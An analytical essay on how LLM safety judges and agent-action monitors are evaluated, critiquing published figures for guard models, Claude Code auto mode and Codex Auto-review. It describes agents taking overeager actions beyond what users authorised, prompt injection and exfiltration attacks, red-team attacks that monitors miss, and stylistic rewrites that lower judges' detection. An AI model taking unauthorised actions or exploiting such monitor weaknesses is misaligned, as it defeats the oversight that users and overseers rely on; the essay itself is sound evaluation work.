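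Lists made little difference. The table compares the stories with the original replies.

| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The first three judges missed more harmful replies but raised fewer false alarms, as they would if the story style had lowered all their scores. By the normal approximation used above, ShieldGemma ranked harmful replies above harmless ones almost as well for the stories as for the originals, so a lower threshold for stories would have restored most of its recall. The HarmBench classifier's ranking was somewhat worse for the stories than for the originals. WildGuard's increase amounts to five of the 50 harmful replies and could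 be partly chance.

A new agent model will often differ from the old one in style, such as by narrating more or writing longer code comments. These results come from chat replies and older, specialised judges, so they don't show how much style would affect a frontier model judging with a written policy. A team can test its own judge in the same way by rewriting the comments and messages around labelled actions without changing the commands.

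### Did four judges really do no better than chance?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a far worse failure. The study asked four open models for 100 kinds of harmful content, using five prompting methods, and collected 6,642 human labels for the replies. On a sample of 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful, four published judges were right little more than half the time. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of one group of replies by Llama 3.1 8B and on 58% of the corresponding replies by a larger Gemma model. JailJudge, another of the four, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the prompting method, so no threshold would have made it accurate on this sample.

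But the sample contained no easy harmless replies. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had first scored every reply, and people labelled only those it flagged. The researchers did this to save effort, because most of the other replies were obvious refusals. This is a form of verification bias, because one judge's scores determined which cases were used to test the others.

Such a sample can make a good judge look useless. Suppose models write 1,000 replies, of which 200 are harmful, 600 are plain refusals and 200 are borderline, meaning they discuss the forbidden subject without giving real help. Judges A and B each flag 80% of the harmful replies, none of the refusals and half of the borderline replies, so both have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.875.

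People now label only the replies that judge A flagged, which are 160 harmful and 100 borderline ones. If the two judges tend to flag the same borderline replies, B might flag 80 of those 100 and only 20 of the other 100. B's specificity among the labelled replies is then 0.20, while its sensitivity is still 0.80 if the judges miss different harmful replies. On a sample of the labelled replies with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, B would be right exactly half the time, compared with 84% on a balanced sample of all the replies. StrongREJECT would also score exactly 50% on the published balanced sample, however good it is, because it flagged every reply in that sample.

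The study contains evidence that its judges share mistakes. One judge was right on 54% of the balanced sample but on only 17% of the replies that the other three had all misclassified. Selecting replies with StrongREJECT could therefore have lowered all four judges' scores substantially. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody labelled the unflagged replies. Labelling a few hundred of them, chosen at random and weighted, would have given an estimate.

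The study's finding about StrongREJECT's false alarms doesn't have this problem, because measuring precision requires labels only for flagged cases. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless.) Counting every flag as a successful attack would therefore have been wrong almost four times in five. The low accuracy of the other four judges also matters to anyone who plans to use a second judge to check the first one's flags.

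The researchers propose an easier benchmark, ReliableBench, as a partial remedy. They ranked the 100 kinds of content by how often the judges had been right and kept the best 41. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). They used the same labels to choose the 41 kinds and to measure accuracy on them, so this is another case of the winner's curse. If all 100 kinds were equally hard to judge and each had an equal share of the balanced sample, the best 41 would still score about 5 to 9 points above average by chance, depending on how many mistakes the judges share.

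Some kinds of content are probably easier to judge, and the researchers found that the 41 remained easier across different models and prompting methods. But they checked this with the same labels they had used to select the 41. They could have selected the 41 using three models' replies and measured the gain on the fourth model's replies.

### From chat to agents

Companies that need a judge for an agent may start with a guard model built for chat. According to *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, models such as LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard mainly classify the last message in a conversation. An agent may take an unsafe action in the middle of a run and then end with a harmless summary, so a check of the last message can miss it.

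Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, measured how well such models judge agents. They ran the same hazardous computer tasks on an agent called OpenClaw, driven by four different models in turn, and gave each judge the resulting trajectories. The published percentages imply 263 runs per model, of which 187 to 244 were unsafe, depending on the model. The table gives recall in percent.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs | Qwen3-235B's runs |
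|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 3.6 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama-Guard-8B, retrained on agent runs | 92.8 | 82.9 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3 | 56.2 | 77.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 88.1 | 85.9 |

LlamaGuard3-8B flagged 7 of the 195 unsafe GPT-5.5 runs and 4 of the 68 safe ones, so its flags did not help identify unsafe runs. There is no reason to expect a lower threshold to help much. After retraining on labelled agent runs, it caught most unsafe runs but also flagged 32 of the 68 safe ones. Those safe runs come from hazardous tasks, so many may be near-misses, and the false-alarm rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

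The developers tested the retrained guard on tasks from a benchmark they had not used for training, but the training and test runs all came from the same agent software, OpenClaw. The results are good evidence of transfer to new tasks, but weaker evidence of transfer to other agent software.

General-purpose judges did better than untrained guards, but their recall could also depend on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 53% of GPT-5.5's unsafe runs and 78% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, a gap of more than five standard errors, which is too large to be chance. All four general-purpose judges in the study had their highest recall on Gemini's runs, which suggests that Gemini's violations were easier to recognise. GPT-5.4's recall varied less between agents, partly because it flagged so many runs, including 39 of GPT-5.5's 68 safe ones.

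Pham, Vu and colleagues' *UNIGUARD* (2026) reports a similar failure. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had F1 scores of 66 to 86 on eight tests of chat prompts and replies but only 9.8 on *ATBench*, which implies that it caught about one unsafe trajectory in twenty. PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised model built to detect policy violations, scored 87.6 on its associated benchmark but 7.1 on *ATBench*.

Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 chat cases in several forms, including agent trajectories, and trained the small Qwen3Guard model to give every form of a case the same label. Its F1 on *ATBench* rose to 66.4, while its scores on chat fell by only 0.35 points on average. The original model may therefore have been able to detect the harmful content in chat but not in a log of tool calls.

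A judge's accuracy can change with the business domain even if the format stays the same. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human and GPT-4.1 scores for telephone agents, using the same rubric for telecom and retail calls. On how safely the agent handled irreversible actions, the average human score in telecom was 0.99 and GPT-4.1's was 0.20. In retail, the averages were 0.69 and 0.51. If a team corrected GPT-4.1's low scores by multiplying them by the retail ratio (0.69/0.51), its telecom average would rise only to 0.27.

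Singh and colleagues suggest that the judge sometimes treated a transfer to a human as a failure when it was the safe course. They work at Sprinklr, a vendor in this field. Some of the human "recall" scores in their tables exceed 1, which is impossible for a true recall. But all three human annotators scored the telecom agents at 0.79 or higher on this measure, so the difference between the domains doesn't depend on one person's labels.

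### When the judge or the agent is updated

A judge can become less accurate even if the team doesn't change it. Pinning the model version prevents this only until the provider retires that version.

When the judge changes, the team can run the new version on recorded actions and compare its verdicts with the stored ones. Suppose an update lowers the sensitivity of the judge in the running example from 0.80 to 0.40 and changes nothing else. On 10,000 recorded actions, 100 of them unsafe, 40 verdicts would change from "flag" to "pass". The team needs labels only for those 40 actions to see what has gone wrong. If the judge's output varies between runs, some verdicts will change even without an update, and the team should first measure how many.

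The overall flag rate would be a poor way to detect the change. It would fall only from 6.74% to 6.34%, because most flags are false alarms and those haven't changed. If the team compared two months of 10,000 actions each, the difference between their flag rates would have a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, so a fall of 0.4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

When the agent changes, recordings of the old agent don't show how well the judge works on the new one. An unchanged judge will return the same verdicts on those recordings and pass its regression test, however badly it judges the new agent's actions. Feng and colleagues' figures suggest that if a company using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge had switched its agent from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5, the judge's recall on similar tasks would have fallen from 78% to 53%, even with the same prompt and policy.

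The team should therefore run the new agent on its test scenarios and have people label the results before release. If the labels show that the threshold has shifted, the team can use them to set a new one, but it will need separate labels to test the adjusted judge.

Tasks, users and attackers also change between releases, so the team needs some labels from live use. Suppose reviewers check 300 random actions a month that the judge passed. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a base rate of 1%, they would find about two missed violations in three months. If sensitivity had fallen to 0.40, they would find about six. This check can reveal a large drop in sensitivity within three months but not a small one, and it doesn't replace testing at each update.

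### What each claim needs

A claim that a judge "is 90% accurate" could cover anything from 200 particular actions to the actions of next year's agents, and broader claims need more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The judge agrees with the labels on these examples | The counts of correct and incorrect verdicts, and whether the team tuned on the examples |
| It will do about as well on new cases from the same source | An untouched random sample from that source, with a confidence interval |
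| It will work on new families of scenarios | Whole families kept out of calibration, with the interval based on the number of families |
| It will work for other agents or at other sites | Several agents or organisations kept out of calibration, with separate error rates for each |
| It works in deployment | Labels for a weighted random sample of live actions, both flagged and passed, using the judge's real input, with new checks after every update |

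In the running example, the second set of 200 actions can be used to estimate the judge's accuracy on new cases of the same kind with the same share of violations. Because the actions all come from one agent, even 20,000 of them wouldn't show how accurate the judge would be on another company's agent.

A few agents are a small sample for a claim about agents in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall on the four agents in *BraveGuard* averages 63%. If those agents were a random sample and recall were normally distributed across agents, the 95% prediction interval for its recall on a fifth agent would run from 24% to 100%. A team would learn more by testing the judge on the agent it plans to use than from that average.

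Medical reporting standards help readers see which claim a study supports. Under STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should publish the full table of test results against true conditions. They should also explain how they handled missing or unclear results, and state whether they chose the threshold in advance and whether the people who determined the true condition knew the test result. Wang and Gao publish such counts for each class, so readers can work out what GLM-5.2's recall would be if missing verdicts counted as passes. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for prediction models, researchers should describe how the evaluation data differ from the development data. For a judge, those differences would include the agents, tasks, tools and policy. NIST, the US standards institute, applies similar principles to language models in its 2026 guidance on automated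 evaluations, including reporting uncertainty and limiting claims to what the evaluation measured.

Pham and colleagues say that their guard generalises better across the formats they tested, but they rightly don't claim that it is robust to new domains, tools or policies.

By this standard, the conclusion of *A Coin Flip for Safety* is too broad. It says that under adversarial testing, state-of-the-art judges are on average "no better than a random coin flip". The data show only that four published judges had an average accuracy of 53 to 57% on one set of replies. Four open models wrote these replies to requests for 100 kinds of harmful content, and StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply as harmful.

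## How was a widely deployed judge of agent actions evaluated?

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen another default. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Several groups have tested auto mode, and their results range from no successful attacks in 720 attempts to 81% of unsafe actions missed. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ so much in their cases and in what they count.

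### Two stages and three sets of cases

Auto mode lets some kinds of action, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. The rest go to the judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its first figures. The judge's first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second stage reasons only about actions the first would block, so it can cancel false alarms but can't catch an unsafe action that the first has let through.

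| Cases | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 tool calls represent everyday work inside Anthropic, and the judge blocked about 40 of them (0.4%). The post calls these false positives but doesn't explain how anyone established that the actions were harmless. If nobody labelled them, 0.4% is just the share of actions blocked, and the true false-positive rate is slightly lower. It is also unclear whether the 10,000 include actions that skip the judge. If half of them skipped it, the judge would have blocked 0.8% of the actions it checked.

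The 1,000 exfiltration attempts are artificial, probably generated by a model, and many disguise what they do. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 4.4% to 7.3%. This estimate is fairly precise, but it applies only to attempts generated in this way, and nobody knows how closely they resemble real leaks.

The 52 overeager actions come closest to the harm that auto mode is meant to prevent. In each, an agent trying to help went further than its user would have approved. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The post doesn't give the share from each source or describe how the later flagging worked.

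If the 17% is 9 misses out of 52, its 95% Wilson interval is 9% to 30%. That count is a guess, because the first stage's 6.6% can't be a simple count out of 52 (three misses would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). Anthropic may have averaged several runs, in which case the 17% is probably an average too.

### Was the test set still a test set?

Anthropic writes that it tuned the first stage to have higher recall than the second "on our real overeagerness testset". It also used this set to decide what the judge should read. A version that received the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on the set than the version it chose. Anthropic also examined the judge's misses and tried to fix them by changing the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm. The 52 cases therefore influenced the judge's design, so they are calibration data by the definition used so far.

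So the 17% miss rate is probably somewhat too low. Suppose Anthropic had picked the best of three equally good designs by their misses on these 52 cases, and any two designs disagreed on a fifth of the cases. By the earlier rule for selection, the winner's measured miss rate would be about 4 percentage points too low. But Anthropic didn't choose on misses alone, since it rejected the variant with the fewest misses, which saw only tool calls.

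Tuning the first stage could have had an effect of similar size. The published rates imply that the second stage lets through about 11% of the unsafe actions that the first stage flags. If the first stage really misses 13% of new overeager actions instead of 6.6%, the two stages together would miss about 23%.

Both effects are smaller than the uncertainty from having only 52 cases. But the post doesn't say how many versions Anthropic tried, whether it edited the second stage's prompt after reading these cases, or whether it set any real cases aside. It says Anthropic would keep adding cases to the set. The August 2026 post gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions.

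### Dangerous commands shown to testers

For its August evaluation, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

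Pairing the verdicts in this way makes the comparison with people fairly strong. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. However, the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so developers might refuse more commands.

The result is weaker as a measure of the judge's sensitivity, because the post doesn't give the number of distinct commands among the 1,053. If all of them were independent cases, the interval for the 89% would be 87% to 91%. But the vendor might have rotated just 20 commands, each shown about 53 times. If auto mode always gave the same verdict on the same command, blocking 18 of the 20 would produce a rate of about 90%, with an interval of 70% to 97%. The actual uncertainty could be anywhere between these two cases, since the same command can get different verdicts in different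 sessions.

The commands were also clear violations, which are usually easier to recognise than an agent's overeager attempt to help. That may be why the judge missed only 11% of them. The experiment included no harmless commands that resembled violations, so it did not measure the judge's false-alarm rate.

In the paired counts, auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers had refused and 88% of those they had approved. The judge is apparently better at recognising dangers that people notice. The 52 earlier cases came partly from actions that employees had denied, so they may leave out some of the harder ones.

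### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every severity level tested.

These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 50 of which contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 50. If it flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,100 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. The post gives no counts that would rule this out.

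The post also does not compare the grading model's scores with human labels. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits. A random sample of all sessions from each mode, including unflagged ones, would give a much better comparison.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May included a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless tool calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial, so sessions of that length would show the same share even if the judge had never caught anything.

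### The attacks that Anthropic never saw

*Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by the UK company Apollo Research, describes a pilot in which Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions and looked for those that auto mode missed. Apollo also used existing benchmarks for judges. According to the account, Anthropic implemented Apollo's recommendations. The miss rates appear only in Anthropic's post.

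According to Anthropic, the work took two weeks and used three sets of synthetic attacks, covering broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then improved the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had kept from Anthropic. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

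This is the best evidence in the August post that an improvement carried over to new cases, because Anthropic couldn't have fitted the judge to attacks it never saw. It doesn't reveal the miss rate on those attacks. If the old judge missed a share m of them, the new one misses

0.5 × m + 0.02 × (1 − m)

which is 4.4% for m = 5%, 7.8% for m = 12% and 11.6% for m = 20%. The post doesn't give m.

The reported miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and held-out attacks combined, but Anthropic had studied some of these attacks while changing the judge. Apollo had also chosen the shared attacks because they had succeeded. If the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, some of those attacks would have failed the second time even if the judge had not changed.

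Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported the fall without mentioning either set. Another trade report described the fall as the result on a held-out set, which would lead readers to believe that the 7% came entirely from unseen attacks.

The number of attacks is also missing. With 100 attacks and a starting miss rate of 12%, the new judge would catch six that the old one missed and miss about two that the old one caught, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 attacks, the counts would be 60 and about 18, and the difference would be unlikely to be chance. The held-out attacks also came from the same team and pilot as the shared ones, so the test supports a claim about further attacks like Apollo's. Another team's attacks might be harder to catch.

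Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. The published miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% come from different kinds of cases (real overeager actions, planted commands and synthetic attacks), so they don't show steady improvement over time. Anthropic hasn't published results for successive versions of the judge on the same set of real cases.

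### Why 720 failed attacks say little about the judge

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or other material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such scenarios, which Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If each scenario counts as one observation, zero successes in 72 scenarios gives an upper limit of 4.1% on the success rate against any one model. The limit would have been 0.4% if all 720 runs had been independent. Both limits apply to the agent and all its defences together.

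The judge had almost nothing to block in this test, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with auto mode switched off and no additional safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. A judge that approved every action would therefore have produced nearly the same result. Auto mode also includes a separate check that scans tool results for planted instructions, which could have stopped those two attacks before the judge had to rule on any action.

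The attacks may have been a poor match for these models, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against the older Claude Opus 4.7. To measure how well the judge stops injections, a tester would need either to use attacks that often succeed without the judge or to give it harmful actions directly.

The attacks tested OpenAI's Codex reviewer slightly better, because more of them worked on the Codex agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) succeeded in Full Access mode, which has no reviewer, and 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded in Auto-review mode, a fall of about 69%. However, Full Access also removes the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, so some of the fall may be due to the sandbox. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

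The post claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, but it gives human results only for the tester experiment and the flagged sessions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he was convinced auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it had still missed 11% of the testers' commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

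### An independent test with unclear authorisation

By then, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had independently tested the judge on a different problem, requests from well-meaning users who leave the target or scope unclear. In one example, the user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when jobs with similar names belong to other people. The researchers wrote 128 such prompts for four kinds of maintenance work, varying how explicitly the prompt named the target, how many targets it could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised.

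Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in auto mode in April 2026 and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

| Actions | Unsafe: blocked | Unsafe: allowed | Safe: blocked | Safe: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the judge (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Never reached the judge (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. The 95% interval, which accounts for several actions coming from the same prompt, is 74% to 87%. The 81% rate is 64 percentage points above Anthropic's figure of 17%.

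The choice of denominator explains about 11 of those points. Auto mode allows some kinds of action without consulting the judge, and these included 51 of the unsafe actions. The judge ruled on the other 91 and missed 64 of them, or 70%. The 81% figure is the one a user needs when deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, while the 70% is for someone trying to improve the judge. Anthropic's post doesn't say whether its 52 cases included any actions that would have skipped the judge.

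Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the mix of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so almost every decision was close to the boundary between the two. Anthropic had already found its judge weak on such cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The miss rate also depends on the mix of work within the benchmark. One of the four kinds of work accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and the miss rate across the other three was 64%.

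The two groups also labelled their cases differently. Anthropic's 52 were actions that a person had denied or that were flagged afterwards. The benchmark counted touching any target outside the authorised set as unsafe, however small the consequences. Its rule also depended on who owned each target, information the judge often lacked because it doesn't receive tool results. Some of the judge's mistakes may therefore have been unavoidable with the input it had.

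Claude Opus used the rule to label each action, and a person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44 (88%). Ji and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82. With only two categories, 88% agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.76, so the comparison must have used more than two. If it included whether auto mode had allowed the action, which the logs recorded, the kappa would overstate agreement about safety.

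The researchers calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But they checked only a fifth of the actions. If the rest had disputed labels at the same rate, about 30 of the 253 labels would be open to dispute. Even if all 30 were allowed actions wrongly labelled unsafe, the miss rate would still be 76%. Labelling errors therefore can't explain much of the gap.

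On these cases, the judge blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it ruled on and 32% of the safe ones. A block therefore gave no information about whether an action was unsafe, and a lower threshold wouldn't have fixed that. Retries inflate the false alarms somewhat, because the agent often repeated a blocked command separately for each target. Without any permission checks, the agent finished 38 of the same 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 in auto mode, a difference that could easily be chance.

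Ji and colleagues say that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and that the difference shows how much results depend on the workload. They describe the 17% as a figure for production traffic, although it comes from 52 selected cases. Their study used one agent model, simulated tools and a single run of each prompt. Anthropic has since given the judge more information about the environment, and the effect on these tasks is unknown.

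*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks from the SABER benchmark. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent model worked without any approval system. But the test replaced the judge's underlying model with one of OpenAI's and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so these aren't results for the judge that Anthropic deploys. The paper also measured harm by task, so a task in which the agent never tries anything dangerous counts as harmless whether or not the judge works.

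The second benchmark pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a safe version that has the same request and command but different effects. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe ones. A judge can't tell the two versions apart if its input is the same for both. In that case, better calibration wouldn't help, but information about the command's effects could.

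### OpenAI's evaluation of Codex Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues published OpenAI's results for the comparable Codex reviewer in April 2026. The reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort, reviews only actions for which the agent asks to leave its sandbox. In a sample of internal OpenAI requests that users had approved, it approved 99.1%. The approval rate was 99.93% when actions that stayed inside the sandbox were also counted. The share denied is 0.9% or 0.07%, depending on the denominator, and it isn't clear which is more comparable to Anthropic's 0.4%.

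User approval is also a doubtful label for a safe action. If users approve requests without reading them, some of the reviewer's denials may have been right and some of its approvals wrong.

OpenAI measured recall on synthetic cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and so missed 9.7%, compared with 17% for Anthropic's auto mode. These rates can't establish which judge is better, because OpenAI's cases are synthetic, Anthropic's are real, and each company applied its own policy.

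For prompt injections, OpenAI reports a recall of 99.3% across three categories of attack. In a footnote, it reports that recall falls to 90.2% when all categories are included, such as destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues write that most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may well be right, but they don't mention a similar review of the cases the reviewer denied.

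The last figure is a recall of 96.1% on the hard part of MonitoringBench, one of the benchmarks that Apollo also used. OpenAI counted a success if the reviewer would have rejected any action in the trajectory, which gives the reviewer many chances to succeed. A reviewer that rejected 1% of harmless actions at random would be credited with catching 18% of trajectories with 20 actions each. The rejection may also come after the harmful action has already run.

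OpenAI gives no case counts for these rates, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals, and it doesn't say in the post whether anyone used the cases to develop the reviewer. It does report that people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. OpenAI also warns in its documentation that Auto-review can make mistakes and is no substitute for a well-designed sandbox.

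### From coding to other work

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. These apps cover much more than coding. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* describes a single app that combines ordinary chat with Cowork, in which users give Claude a task to carry out.

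Anthropic says it used the findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the data in its post are specific to Claude Code. The testers' commands, the flagged sessions and Apollo's attacks all came from coding. A claim about other apps would need labelled actions from those apps, because the tools, the typical requests and the consequences of a mistake may differ. For example, a developer can often restore a deleted file from version control but can't take back an email that someone has read.
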